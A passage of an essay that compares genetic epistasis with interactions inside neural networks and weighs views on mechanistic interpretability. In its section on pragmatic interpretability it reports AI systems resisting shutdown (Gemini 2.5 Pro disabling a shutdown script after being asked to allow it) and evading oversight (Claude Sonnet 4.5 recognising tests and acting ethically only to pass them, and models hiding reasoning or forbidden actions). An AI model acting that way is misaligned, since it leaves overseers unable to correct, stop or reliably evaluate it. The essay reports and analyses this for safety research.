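# Does an Epistasis Problem Limit Circuit-Level Understanding of Neural Networks?

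## Genes, features and what it means for parts to interact

In genetics, epistasis means that the effect of a gene, or of one variant of a gene, depends on which other variants are present. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal parts. Both fields have difficulty getting from a list of parts to an explanation of the whole. Geneticists have tied thousands of places in the human genome to traits such as height and diabetes, but they have worked out the causal pathways for few of them. Interpretability researchers can list millions of "features" inside a language model, and they hope to use them to explain its behaviour. A list of each part's effect explains much of the whole if the parts act more or less independently, but it could be long and accurate and still explain little if each effect depends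 heavily on the other parts. "Epistasis problem" is used here as a label for the second case and is not an established term in either field.

### Testing the genome one place at a time

A human genome is a string of about three billion DNA letters, nearly all of them the same from one person to the next. A *locus* is a place in the string where people differ, and the alternative versions found there are its *variants*. Researchers can test whether the differences at a locus are associated with a *trait*, which is anything one can record about a person, such as height, blood pressure or whether they have diabetes. Everyone inherits one set of DNA from each parent, so a person carries zero, one or two copies of a given variant.

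A genome-wide association study, or GWAS, scans many people's genomes for loci whose variants are associated with a trait. To study a disease, researchers read the DNA of people with and without it at up to millions of loci, and test at each locus whether the patients carry more copies of a variant than the others. If the variant makes up 33% of the copies among patients and 30% among everyone else, and the study is large enough to rule out chance, researchers report the locus as associated with the disease. *Link Functions in Multi-Locus Genetic Models* (Clayton, 2012) describes the usual test, which codes the three possible genotypes at a locus as evenly spaced numbers and uses no data from other loci. This coding makes the test most sensitive to a variant that multiplies the odds of disease by the same factor with each extra copy.

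The effect that a GWAS assigns to a variant is therefore an average over the genetic *backgrounds* of the study's participants, meaning the variants each person has elsewhere in the genome. Testing loci in pairs would reveal more, but a million loci make about 500 billion pairs.

### From activations to features

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Training sets its *weights*, the fixed numbers it multiplies by and adds. The network uses these weights to compute successive layers of intermediate numbers, its *activations*, from each input, and then an output. In a language model, the input is text and the output is a score for every word or word fragment that could come next.

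The network's designers built it from *components*: layers, the individual neurons in them, and attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews why explaining these components one by one has had disappointing results. A single neuron or attention head often responds to several unrelated things, and some representations seem to spread over several layers.

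One explanation is the *superposition hypothesis*. A layer whose activity consists of 4,000 numbers can represent far more than 4,000 concepts if only a few are active at any moment. Each concept would then have its own direction in the layer's activity, a fixed pattern of how much each of the 4,000 numbers goes up or down when the concept is present. Interpretability researchers usually use *feature* to mean such a direction.

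Nobody can read these directions off the weights, so researchers train a second, small network to find them. The most common kind is the *sparse autoencoder*. It takes the activity x of one layer on some input and works in two steps. First an encoder computes a strength for each of m dictionary entries, where m is usually much larger than the number of dimensions in x:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

ReLU turns every negative number into zero, so an entry can be fully off. Then a decoder tries to rebuild the original activity by adding up directions, each multiplied by its strength:

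x̂ = c + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₘvₘ

Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions v so as to make the following quantity small, averaged over a great many inputs:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on every active entry, which drives most strengths to zero on any one input. The researcher sets the penalty's weight, λ. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the few strongest entries. When training ends, the directions v₁ to vₘ form a *feature dictionary*. Researchers then look at the texts on which an entry is strongly active, guess what those texts have in common and name the entry.

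The decoder reconstructs a layer's activity only by adding features together. The later layers that process this activity are not linear, so two features that add in the reconstruction can still have effects on behaviour that do not add. Sharkey and colleagues make the related complaint that a dictionary breaks up the activations entering and leaving the network's mechanisms but does not describe the mechanisms themselves.

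To explain a network's behaviour in terms of features or components, researchers look for a *circuit*, a set of parts and their connections that is thought to produce a particular behaviour. Their basic test is *ablation*. They set a part's activity to zero, or to its average over many unrelated inputs, then run the rest of the computation and see how much worse the output gets. As in genetics, the effect is measured against a background, which here is the rest of the network and the current input.

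### Three meanings of epistasis

The word "epistasis" has been ambiguous for most of its history. It goes back to the English biologist William Bateson, an early champion of Mendel, who used coat colour in mice as an example. Bateson (1907), in *Facts Limiting the Theory of Heredity*, explained that a grey mouse has all the factors for colour, a black mouse lacks the grey factor, and a chocolate mouse lacks both the grey and the black factors. The grey factor hides the black one. Geneticists already used "dominant" for one version of a factor hiding another version of the same factor, but grey and black were separate factors. Bateson proposed calling a character "epistatic" if it has to be "lifted off" before the one beneath can appear. In this first sense, epistasis is *masking*. A breeder who sorted mice only into grey, black and chocolate, and who owned only grey ones, would find that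 the black factor had no effect.

Eleven years later, Fisher (1918) gave a similar word a different meaning. *The Correlation between Relatives on the Supposition of Mendelian Inheritance* set out to show that a large number of Mendelian factors could account for continuous variation in traits like height and for the degree to which relatives resemble each other. The calculation was simplest if the factors' effects added up, and Fisher called any deviation from addition between different factors "epistacy". Fisher split the contributions of imperfectly additive factors into an additive part and a residue, and wrote that the residue acts much like "an arbitrary error introduced into the measurements". Epistasis in this sense is a *statistical deviation*, and it is a property of a population. If the variants become more or less common, the best-fitting additive part and the residue both change,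 even though the genes' effects within any individual stay the same.

The third meaning concerns *mechanisms in one organism*. *The complete compositional epistasis detection in genome-wide association studies* lists it as functional epistasis, meaning molecular interaction in its biological context. In the mouse fur example, the interacting molecules are known. A receptor on the pigment cells switches on dark pigment. The agouti protein, the product of what Bateson knew as the grey factor, periodically blocks that receptor, which leaves each hair banded.

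The three senses need not apply together. Two proteins can depend on each other in every cell of every mouse while the population shows almost no statistical epistasis, for instance if nearly all the mice carry the same variant of one of them. Clayton attributes much of the dispute over epistasis in human disease to people shifting from one sense to another.

Ablating parts of a neural network and measuring the effect on a single input is most like an experiment on one organism. If the researcher averages the effect over thousands of inputs, the result resembles Fisher's quantity and depends on which inputs were used.

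### A formula for interaction

Let d stand for damage, the amount by which some score falls when a researcher removes a part. Write d(A) for the damage from removing A alone, d(B) for removing B alone and d(AB) for removing both. The interaction between A and B is the damage from removing them together minus the sum of the separate damages:

E(A,B) = d(AB) − d(A) − d(B)

If E is zero, the parts are *additive*, and two single tests already tell the researcher what the double test would show.

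Now take two parts that back each other up. The intact system scores 10. Removing either part leaves 9, because the other takes over most of its work. Removing both leaves 2. The damages are 1, 1 and 8, so

E(A,B) = 8 − 1 − 1 = 6.

Testing A and B one at a time would make them seem minor, because the two separate drops add up to only 2 points, while removing both parts lowers the score by 8. The interaction of 6 points also measures how much A's importance depends on B. Removing A lowers the score by 1 point when B is in place and by 7 when B is already gone, a difference of 6.

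Parts that work in series give the opposite result. Bateson's address mentions plants whose flower colour needs two factors together, and the sweet pea became the textbook case. A white variety lacking one factor, crossed with a white variety lacking the other, can have purple offspring. If purple scores 1 and white scores 0, removing either factor lowers the score by 1. Removing both also lowers it by 1, because the first removal already eliminates the colour. The interaction is therefore 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Single tests overstate the factors' combined effect because each test attributes all of the colour to one factor. An attention head whose only use is to feed a second head would show the same pattern.

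The sign of an interaction depends on whether we score damage or fitness. When we score damage, a positive interaction means that losing the parts together is worse than their separate effects would suggest. Yeast geneticists score fitness (usually growth), so their signs are reversed, and the backup pair above would score −6. In *The Balance of Weak and Strong Interactions in Genetic Networks*, a negative interaction is one in which the double mutant does worse than expected from the two single mutants. The extreme case is a pair of mutations that together make the cell unviable.

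The sign reverses in the same way whenever one measures the trait itself instead of the damage to it. Quanta Magazine's *How Genetic Surprises Complicate the Old Doctrine of DNA* describes a hypothetical flower whose stem is normally 40 centimetres long. One mutation makes it 50, another makes it 30, and the two together make it 10, although adding their separate effects would predict 40. The interaction is 10 − 50 − 30 + 40 = −30 centimetres when measured as stem length, and +30 when measured as damage (length lost).

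With three parts, the formula has to take out everything that the pairs and the single parts already explain:

E(A,B,C) = d(ABC) − d(AB) − d(AC) − d(BC) + d(A) + d(B) + d(C)

The signs alternate with the size of the group, and they go on alternating for four parts or more. In general,

E(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) d(T),

where the sum runs over every subset T of the group S, the bars count the members of a group, and removing nothing does no damage. Suppose three parts can each do a job alone, and the score falls from 10 to 2 only when all three are gone. Every single damage is 0 and so is every pairwise damage, which makes all the pairwise interactions 0 as well. The three-way interaction is 8. A researcher who tested every part and every pair would have seen nothing.

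Jansma (2025), in *A Mereological Approach to Higher-Order Structure in Complex Systems*, traces these alternating sums to the Möbius inversion theorem and finds that they underlie notions of interaction in several sciences, including epistasis in genetics and synergy in artificial intelligence. The theorem also works in reverse, so adding up the interactions of all orders, with single effects counted as the first order, gives the total damage exactly. In the backup case, 1 + 1 + 6 = 8. A system with interactions can therefore still be described by a sum, but the sum may need many terms, since n parts have 2ⁿ subsets. A theory that names only the parts and their separate effects keeps the lowest-order terms and leaves out the rest on the assumption that they are small.

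### Interaction depends on the scale

Suppose the intact score is 100, removing either part halves it, and removing both leaves 25. Each single removal does 50 points of damage and the double removal does 75, so the interaction is 75 − 50 − 50 = −25. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, each single removal lowers the score by 1 and the double removal lowers it by 2, so the interaction is zero. Both calculations are right, because "no interaction" means that the effects add on the chosen scale.

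Yeast geneticists have argued for years over whether to add or multiply the effects of mutations, because multiplying is a natural way to combine growth rates. *The strength of genetic interactions scales weakly with mutational effects* finds that multiplying the relative growth rates of two single knockouts adequately predicts that of the double knockout, which is equivalent to adding the effects on a log scale. *A self-consistent probabilistic formulation for inference of interactions* applies both rules to the same yeast data and gets different scores for the same pairs of genes.

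The rule that gives the expected value for the double mutant is called the *neutrality function*. *The Product neutrality function defining genetic interactions emerges from mechanistic models* says that geneticists should define it so that most pairs of mutations come out as non-interacting. That is sensible if the aim is to pick out unusual pairs, but it also means that a low count of interacting pairs partly results from the definition. This matters when someone cites such a count as evidence that genes mostly act alone.

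In studies of human disease, whether two variants count as interacting can depend on the scale used to measure risk. Suppose 1% of people with neither variant fall ill, 2% of people with only one of them, and 4% of people with both. If risks add, 3% of people with both should fall ill, so there is an interaction of one percentage point. On a log scale there is no interaction, because each variant doubles the risk. Clayton recounts that Neil Risch, in work from 1990, treated additive risks as a sign of two causes acting separately and used multiplicative risks as the model of epistasis. Geneticists then moved to logistic regression, which uses the logit, the logarithm of the odds. For a rare disease, the logit is nearly the same as the logarithm of the risk, so multiplicative risks became the standard case of *no* epistasis.

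Clayton also shows that testing each locus while ignoring the others, as a GWAS normally does, is the best strategy if effects add on the logit scale, and that it loses much statistical power only when joint effects exceed the product of the separate ones. Data can sometimes settle which scale fits. For type 1 diabetes, Clayton estimated that the known loci combine slightly less than multiplicatively, and found no evidence that the raw risks add.

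The same question arises for neural networks, with almost the same mathematics. A language model gives each possible next word a raw score, called a *logit*, and a final step converts the logits into probabilities. With two candidate answers, if the right one's logit is higher by z, its probability is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose the right answer leads by 6 and each of two ablations reduces the lead by 3. Measured in logits, the damage is 3 from each ablation alone and 6 from both together, so the interaction is zero. Measured in probabilities, the model falls from 99.8% to 95.3% with either part gone and to 50% with both gone, so the interaction is about +41 percentage points, and the pair looks like a strong backup system. If the lead is instead 2 and each ablation reduces it by 4, the effects on the logits still add exactly, but the probability falls from 88% to 12% with either part gone and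 to 0.2% with both gone, so the interaction is about −64 points. Both nonzero interactions come entirely from the curve that converts logits into probabilities, which is flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

Logits are usually better than probabilities for studying how parts combine. In most current language models, the components add their outputs to a shared running total, and the last step computes the logits from that total, although a rescaling along the way keeps the contributions from adding exactly. Probabilities are closer to what users encounter. An interaction that arises only from the curve converting logits to probabilities can still matter to someone who wants to know whether a model will give a dangerous answer, because it changes how likely that answer is. A measured interaction is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which scale it is on.

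Some interactions persist on any scale that keeps better scores above worse ones, while others depend on the scale. In the backup pair with scores of 10, 9 and 2, the interaction of 6 disappears if the gap between 9 and 10 is stretched to equal the gap between 2 and 9. But if the backup is perfect, removing either part alone leaves the score unchanged, and removing both lowers it a lot. No such stretching can eliminate this interaction, because two effects of zero add up to zero on every scale. Bateson's masking also persists, as do interactions in which removing A lowers the score while B is present but raises it once B is gone. Testing parts one at a time is most misleading in these persistent cases.

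### How well the two vocabularies match

| In genetics | In a neural network | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Locus | Feature | Weakest: a locus is a physical place, while a second model learns the feature |
| Knockout of a gene | Ablation | Good, though a knockout usually acts throughout an organism's development and an ablation only while the trained network runs |
| Trait | Behaviour | Good: both need a chosen measure and a chosen scale |
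| Genetic background | All other components, plus the input | Good: in a network, researchers can hold it exactly fixed |
| Causal pathway | Circuit | Fair: both are hypotheses about how parts produce an effect |

The first row needs the most caution. A gene is a stretch of DNA at a known location, and it exists before anyone runs a GWAS. Features come from a trained autoencoder, and changing its number of entries, λ or training text can produce a different dictionary of features. Sharkey and colleagues concede that the field has no satisfactory formal definition of a feature. They cite a case in which dictionaries learned from general text mostly lacked a good entry for refusing harmful requests, while dictionaries learned from chat-formatted text had one. Dictionaries also miss some of the information the model uses. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from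 a dictionary of 16 million entries, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

The two lists also have different criteria for inclusion. A GWAS list includes a locus because its variants are associated with a trait, while a feature dictionary includes an entry because it helps reconstruct a layer's activity, even though it may have no noticeable effect on any behaviour. Attention heads and neurons would be a better match for genes in one respect, since they too are existing parts of the system being studied, but researchers began looking for features because these units have mixed responses.

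Jansma's central claim is that how one divides a system into parts determines the interactions among those parts. The division therefore affects the size of any interaction one measures. Geneticists took much of their division from the chromosome, while interpretability researchers are still choosing theirs. Using a different dictionary of features can change the interactions even when the network's weights stay the same.

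## Three views of what a list of parts can explain

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much a list of a network's parts can explain. Some think the parts depend on one another in so many small ways that no list of them will explain the network. Others expect this approach to succeed with networks where it struggled with genomes, because researchers can read and change everything inside a network. A third view, which the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved towards, is that safety work needs reliable prediction and intervention more than a full explanation. People can hold more than one of these views, and the best-known sceptic recommends some of the same methods as the two teams.

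### A complex system with no short explanation

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott put the sceptical case in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They class neural networks, like the weather, living things and minds, as complex systems, with "countless weak nonlinear connections between huge numbers of components". Such systems have emergent properties, which appear only when there are enough components. Meteorologists do not track every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that people who study neural networks should also start from large-scale patterns.

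Hendrycks and Hiscott add an argument about compression. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while a person can keep roughly a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture how the model behaves, a vastly smaller program could probably have done the same job. They cite the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could recognise pedestrians in images, the problem would have been solved long ago. A summary might still cover the common cases, but it would lose the unusual ones, where Hendrycks and Hiscott think many of the risks are.

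The compression argument concerns length, and it would hold even if no two parts interacted. If a behaviour were the exact sum of ten billion small contributions, no paragraph could describe it in full, but testing the parts one at a time would reveal everything about it. A computer could then use a list of the results to predict the effect of removing any group of parts. The argument also sets a high standard, because it requires one explanation of everything the model does. Programmers can maintain millions of lines of software that nobody keeps in mind as a whole, because they can usually understand the code relevant to a fault without the rest. Whether the same is true of a network depends on how much its parts interact.

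Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's track record, and two of their cases involve interaction. In 2021, researchers studying the language model BERT found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most activated a certain neuron, but the pattern vanished when they switched to another collection of text. In 2023, a DeepMind group spent months finding the units that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, used for one task. When they changed the task's format slightly, those units explained less of the performance. The input is part of a unit's background, so in both cases a finding from one background failed to carry over to another. Other items on the list are weaker evidence about networks themselves. One shows a fault in a tool, saliency maps, which are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that affected a model's output but barely changed when researchers randomised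 some of the model's layers.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also note in their AI Frontiers essay that models often keep most of their behaviour after researchers delete whole layers. They take this to mean that components matter less than the organisation between them. But a layer whose deletion does little damage may be unimportant or may have a backup, and researchers could only find out which by deleting layers in combination.

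### The argument in genetic terms

Hendrycks and Hiscott mention biology only in general, and never genetics or epistasis. Still, genetics offers a sharper version of their argument, because geneticists have a way to measure how far effects fail to add. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. *Many small causes.* A behaviour depends on a great many parts, most of which contribute only slightly.
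2. *Dependence on background.* How much a part contributes, and sometimes in which direction, changes with the state of the other parts.
3. *Too many combinations.* Researchers cannot test the parts in all the combinations that might matter.
4. *No compact pathway.* So no short chain of causes, pieced together from tests of single parts, will reliably predict the behaviour in backgrounds that nobody has tested.

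The conclusion needs all three premises. If there are only a few causes, strong interactions are no great obstacle. For example, the sweet pea is purple only when two factors are present together, and stating that requirement explains the color. If effects do not depend on background, the list may be very long, but the effects can be summed. The omnigenic model, which proposes that nearly every gene active in the relevant tissues affects a trait a little, is mainly a claim about the number of causes, and one could accept it while thinking epistasis unimportant.

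The third premise looks the safest of the three, but a large number of combinations is a problem only if many of them matter. A dictionary of 16 million features contains about 128 trillion pairs. At a million tests a second, testing them all would take four years, and testing all the triples would take about 22 million years. However, a full account of how twenty parts combine, which could need over a million terms, needs only 210 (20 single effects and 190 pairs) if no group larger than a pair interacts. The sceptics' argument therefore also requires that interactions among large groups be substantial, or that the important pairs be scattered so irregularly that researchers can't tell where to look.

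Even "weak" connections can make a list of separate effects misleading. Suppose removing any one of 1,000 parts alone does 0.01 points of damage, and each of the 499,500 pairs has an interaction of size 0.0001, a hundredth of a single effect. The single effects sum to 10. If all the interactions have the same sign, they sum to about 50 and outweigh the single effects when all the parts are removed at once. If their signs are random, they nearly cancel, and their sum is typically around 0.07. Hendrycks and Hiscott's description of a system with countless weak nonlinear connections fits both cases, so it does not settle whether a list of separate effects would be a good guide.

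### What researchers can do to a network but not to a genome

Optimists about interpretability start their argument with the access researchers have to neural networks. Sharkey and colleagues point out that people who study networks have more access and control than biological systems permit. Researchers can read every activation, alter any part, and rerun the same input.

Measuring the interaction between two parts on one prompt takes only four runs. If the researcher also fixes the language model's random word choices, the runs differ almost only in which parts are removed. Geneticists who study humans cannot rerun someone's life with one variant changed. A GWAS has to compare different people, and it needs a very large number of them so that their other differences in genes, diet, age and income average out. Yeast geneticists can delete genes singly and in pairs, so their position is closer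 to that of the interpretability researcher.

Access of this kind makes interactions measurable. It doesn't reduce the number of possible combinations, but it lets researchers ignore most of them on any one input. If 100 of the 16 million features are active at one point in a text, researchers have only 4,950 pairs of active features to test there, compared with 128 trillion pairs in the whole dictionary. Attribution graphs, which map how features influenced one another on a single prompt, benefit from the same narrowing. But the result applies only to that prompt, and the next prompt may activate a different hundred features.

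Sharkey and colleagues consider an explanation good if it helps people predict what a network will do or achieve some other practical goal. In their programme, researchers first decompose the network into parts, then describe what each part does, then check the description by testing its predictions. Usefulness is a more modest standard than the complete account that Hendrycks and Hiscott have in mind, and it allows an explanation to be good enough for one purpose and useless for another.

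Besides the faults of feature dictionaries already described, they note that training dictionaries for large models is expensive and that the method leaves the *geometry* of features unexplained. In some models, the representations of the seven days of the week lie in order around a circle. A list with an entry for each day would omit the circle, which the model could use to work out that three days after Friday is Monday. In such a case, the relations between entries are part of the explanation, so the list is incomplete whether or not the entries interact.

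The optimists make the comparison with genetics explicitly. Eric Ho, who founded and runs the interpretability company Goodfire, discussed it in *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview published by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Roelof Botha, one of the hosts, said Goodfire's work sounded like the Human Genome Project, because people first learned to read DNA and are now starting to edit it to treat disease and improve crops. Ho agreed and said, "We think about that analogy a lot." He also contrasted interpretability with neuroscience, where researchers spend a lot of time getting any signal from a single neuron. Interpretability researchers, he said, have "perfect access to the neurons, the parameters, the weights".

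Ho, who admitted to being "very biased" about the prospects, hopes people will be able not only to explain models but also to shape them throughout training, as a gardener shapes a bonsai, and to make precise edits that remove harmful behaviour. Ho's historical precedent is the steam engine. People built and enlarged steam engines before they had a theory of heat, and the engines sometimes blew up. Thermodynamics made them safer. The genome is a less encouraging precedent than either speaker suggested. Sequencing gave biologists the genome's text but did not reveal the causal pathways behind most traits. Successful gene edits do not show otherwise, because an edit can work when one gene has a large and well-understood effect, even if most traits have no such gene.

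Goodfire's researchers have since made a stronger case, which starts from single neurons rather than dictionary features. Researchers turned to feature dictionaries because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence, some of which Cammarata had helped to collect. On this account, most of the apparent mixing came from faulty network designs and weak tools. Much of the rest comes from neurons that start to detect related patterns during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think the patterns it detects had nothing in common.

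Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, support the idea. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately. Roughly 90% of the poles had one main job, and another 7% had two related ones. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but it used older tools on an older model. Cammarata presents all this as a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on how weak activity is treated and what counts as one job. The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also finds that neurons have short descriptions and fire predictably.

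If this holds up, interpretability researchers would have a set of parts to start from, as geneticists always have, without training a second model to find them. That would not show that the parts act independently. The grey factor in Bateson's mice has a single clear function, yet it masks another factor. Researchers can likewise know what makes a neuron fire without knowing whether its effect on the output stays the same when other neurons change.

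Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), researchers at Anthropic, describe the same difficulty in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They state the ambitious hope as reading a network like a computer program, with a description that holds in every context. Unlike Cammarata, they treat neurons as mixed, with contributions that depend on context. They think even a perfect list of features would leave a problem, because features have to pass through a shared channel with far fewer dimensions than there are features. As a result, when researchers calculate from the weights how strongly one feature feeds another, they find many connections that do nothing useful, including some between features that are never active together. Turner and colleagues call these connections *interference weights*.

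Interference could make a network look more entangled than it is. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an earlier Anthropic model, many of the calculated connections went unused across millions of words and word fragments. If researchers could remove such connections from their explanation, what remains might be sparse enough to read. But a connection that never matters on ordinary text could start to matter on a strange input that activates both features it links, so someone worried about edge cases would hesitate to remove it.

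### Prediction and intervention before pathways

Ho described measuring progress by the share of a network's activity that the extracted features can reconstruct, then working to raise that share. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 doing roughly this with sparse autoencoders and was unimpressed. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, the team explains that a perfect reconstruction would be wonderful but seems unrealistic, and that nobody knew what a somewhat smaller error implied about what the method could do. The team had improved its scores for half a year but learned little about whether the features were useful.

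The team no longer tries to reverse-engineer networks completely. Its members were disappointed with the progress of such work, both their own and others', and found that most existing techniques work poorly on the behaviour that now matters, in which large models act over many steps and reason at length. They now choose problems they think must be solved for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to turn out well. For each project they pick a *proxy task*, a concrete test on today's models that tracks the larger goal. They try the simplest methods first, including prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, training probes (simple classifiers that read a property from a network's activity), and *steering* (adding or subtracting a direction in the model's activations while it runs).

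Their leading example is work at Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of such behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. A team under Jack Lindsey found a direction in the model's activity that correlated with awareness of being tested, and subtracted it. The measured rate rose to about 8%. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that the researchers could get such a direction by taking the difference between the model's activations on prompts about being in a test and prompts about talking to a real user. He stresses how crude this was. The method didn't require a circuit for test awareness or a list of the features involved.

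In a second example, the DeepMind team predicted what would stop a behaviour without looking inside the model to find which components produced it. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down partway through, but left it able to disable the shutdown script. Sometimes it disabled the script, even after being asked to allow the shutdown. From its written reasoning, the researchers guessed that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. As they predicted, it always complied once the prompt made clear that shutdown took absolute precedence.

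Lists of features are still useful in this approach. Nanda finds that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations a researcher hadn't thought of, but worse than simple probes and steering at detecting or changing a concept the researcher can already name. The team had expected a detector built from a few interpretable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this mostly proved false. So a list of features is more useful for finding hypotheses than as a set of components for building an explanation.

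Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar turn. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team long focused mainly on understanding networks fully, by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how they interact. It now prioritises research that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team works on detecting misaligned thinking that a model does not put into words, tracing unwanted behaviour to its root causes, and the basic science of how models think and generalise, studied at several levels of abstraction.

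Lindsey's reasons make internal methods more urgent and weaken the lesson of the shutdown example. Reading a model's reasoning works only if the model writes it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. There have also been incidents to investigate, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

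These two announcements partly fit the view of Hendrycks and Hiscott, who had already written that safety does not depend on mechanistic understanding. They recommend *representation engineering*, which looks for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and uses those patterns to control the model. Steering against test awareness is an example. But the two teams give slow progress, the usefulness of simpler methods and urgent need as their reasons for changing course. These reasons do not show that interactions make a full explanation impossible, and the DeepMind team says expressly that it cannot rule out success for more ambitious work given time.

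The pragmatic approach also faces the problem of background. The 8% figure describes a model with a direction subtracted from its activity. Treating it as the rate at which the unaltered model would misbehave towards real users assumes that the subtraction removed the model's suspicion and changed little else that affects its conduct. A direction that is safe to subtract on one set of prompts might have a different effect on another. Geneticists take a similar risk when they use a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the estimated effects of many variants, without requiring knowledge of the pathways. Such predictions can be good where they have been checked and poor elsewhere. Pragmatists respond by continuing to check, which is easier for dangers that can be reproduced in a test than for those that appear only in use.

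### Where the views divide on the facts

Some of the disagreement is about taste and strategy, such as how long to back a slow line of research. The rest depends on five questions that evidence can help answer.

- **Was epistasis what stopped geneticists from getting from loci to pathways?** If the main obstacle lay elsewhere, for example in working out which gene a variant affects, the sceptical argument loses its precedent. Networks could still have an epistasis problem, but the history of genetics would be no reason to expect one.
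- **How large are the interactions inside neural networks?** Their size matters relative to the separate effects of the parts, on a stated scale, and so does whether many small ones accumulate or cancel. Strong interactions among a few components are compatible with a readable circuit.
- **Do features reduce them?** A good choice of parts might yield pieces that act more independently than attention heads or layers do. If features interact just as much, then giving the parts understandable names makes the list easier to read without making it a better predictor.
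- **Can researchers find the important interactions without testing every combination?** Access to the weights and activations is worth most if strong interactions are few and leave traces that a researcher can follow. If they are common and irregular, being able to run any experiment is little help in choosing which to run.
- **Does safety need pathways?** A detector or a steering direction may be enough against a known danger that researchers can reproduce. Confidence about how a model will act in a situation that nobody has tried may require knowing why it acts as it does, and it is there that a missing pathway would cost the most.

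## Why thousands of genetic loci yielded few causal pathways

Geneticists struggled to trace loci to causal pathways mainly because they could not tell which variant at a locus mattered, which gene it affected or in which cells, and because they found far more causes per trait than they had expected, nearly all with tiny effects. These problems are separate from epistasis and would have arisen even if every effect had simply added up.

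### More than 12,000 variants for one trait

Human geneticists once expected a handful of loci per trait. *An expanded view of complex traits* (Boyle, Li and Pritchard, 2017) cites a 1999 study of autistic siblings that put the number of loci involved in autism at perhaps 15 or more, which was strikingly high at the time.

Thousands of genetic loci are now associated with height alone. *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues, 2022) pooled 281 studies of 5.4 million people, tested about 1.4 million variants, and found 12,111 that were independently associated with height. Reanalysing a 2010 study of 130,000 people by the same method gives 240 such variants. The 12,111 variants lie in 7,209 stretches of DNA, which average about 90,000 letters long and together cover about 21% of the genome.

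The summed effects of these variants account for about 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry, who made up three-quarters of the sample, and for 10 to 20% in other groups. The 7,209 stretches contain essentially all the variation that common variants can explain in people of European ancestry, so the map of loci for that group is nearly complete. A shortage of loci is therefore no longer the main obstacle to understanding the biology of height, but Yengo and colleagues still call the identification of the genes and mechanisms "a key bottleneck".

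### Where the route from locus to pathway breaks off

In Gladstone Institutes' *Genomic Maps Untangle the Complex Roots of Disease*, Stanford geneticist Mineto Ota compares the situation to a map with a starting point and a destination but no roads between them. The first difficulty is finding which variants at a locus are causal. People inherit DNA in long blocks, so a variant usually comes with the same neighbours. If one variant makes people taller, its usual neighbours will also be associated with height, typically within 10,000 to 100,000 letters. When two variants always occur together, a study cannot separate their effects, however many participants it has. A locus may also hold several causal variants. Near *ACAN*, a gene whose mutations can cause short stature, Yengo and colleagues found 25 independent signals within 100,000 letters of one another.

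The height prediction was about a quarter as accurate for people of African ancestry as for people of European ancestry. Yengo and colleagues estimate that up to about 84% of this loss comes from differences in how common the variants are and in which variants tend to be inherited together. The estimated effects of individual variants were fairly similar across ancestry groups, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.99. Epistasis is one of several possible explanations for the rest of the loss, because a variant's effect could depend on genetic background, which differs between ancestry groups.

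A geneticist who has found the causal variant still has to find the gene it affects. A variant inside a gene may change the protein that the gene encodes, which makes the connection clear. But most GWAS hits lie outside the protein-coding DNA and probably change how active some gene is. Up to 31% of the height variants are more than 50,000 letters from any gene. Guessing the nearest gene works fairly well but can be wrong. Researchers also have to test the variant in the right type of cell, because a stretch of DNA that raises a gene's activity in the liver may do nothing in fat or blood.

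The effects are also very small. In the height data that Boyle and colleagues analysed, the median effect was 1.43 millimetres for significant variants and 0.14 millimetres for variants across the whole genome. *A practical view of fine-mapping and gene prioritization* warns that current laboratory tests may be unable to reproduce effects this subtle, or the interactions among genes and environments that population studies might detect. *Exploring the omnigenic architecture of selected complex traits* points out that even after researchers have assigned variants to genes, they often don't know how those genes affect the trait.

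Interpretability researchers avoid most of these difficulties because they can alter any part of the network they want to explain. They can even alter one of two features that always appear together without altering the other. Only one of these difficulties, a large number of causes with small effects, could be just as bad in a network.

### What it took to trace one locus

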